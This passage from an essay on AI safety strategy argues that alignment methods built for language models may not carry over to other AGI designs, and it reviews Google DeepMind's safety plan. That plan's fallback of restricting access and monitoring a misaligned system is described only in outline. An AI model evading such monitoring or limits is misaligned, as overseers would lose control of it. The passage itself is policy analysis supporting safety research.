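To replace these guesses with evidence, researchers could apply several alignment methods developed for language models to an agent of another design, such as a robot that plans with one of LeCun's world models, and measure how much of the benefit remains. The experiment would cost little compared with training a leading model, and the result would improve decisions about alignment priorities whichever research program reaches AGI.

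### Plans that assume the present route

Laboratories have to decide what their researchers work on before they know that answer. Two interpretability teams, which try to work out what happens inside a model, have moved towards the leading program. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that developers must solve on the way to AGI. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a complete understanding of neural networks to research that should affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Each decision makes sense by itself, but together they reduce the amount of slow research, which Ord worries people will neglect.

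Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explicitly assumes that the current paradigm will continue, so that for the foreseeable future progress will come mainly from more computing power and data, better algorithms, and more computation when a model answers. It also treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible. It therefore favours safety measures that developers can quickly add to the way they already train models. It says that more theoretical approaches might offer firmer guarantees but would probably not be ready in time.

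The plan has two lines of defence against a misaligned system. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The second is to limit the damage if that fails, by restricting what the system can reach and monitoring what it does.

If the assumption about the paradigm is wrong, the plan has no alternative measures for an AGI of another design. Much of the second line of defense would probably still work, because access limits don't depend on how a system learned. Researchers would need to rebuild the training methods, and some might not work at all.

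Whether Google DeepMind could rebuild its safety measures in time depends on another assumption in its plan, that abilities will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow steadily. Gradual progress would let researchers test their methods on weaker systems and correct them. But a new paradigm is one of the most likely causes of a sudden jump, so this assumption could easily fail together with the assumption that the current paradigm will continue. Assigning a few researchers to the most credible rival designs would cost little and help guard against this. They could begin by finding out which of the plan's measures work on a system that never learned from text.
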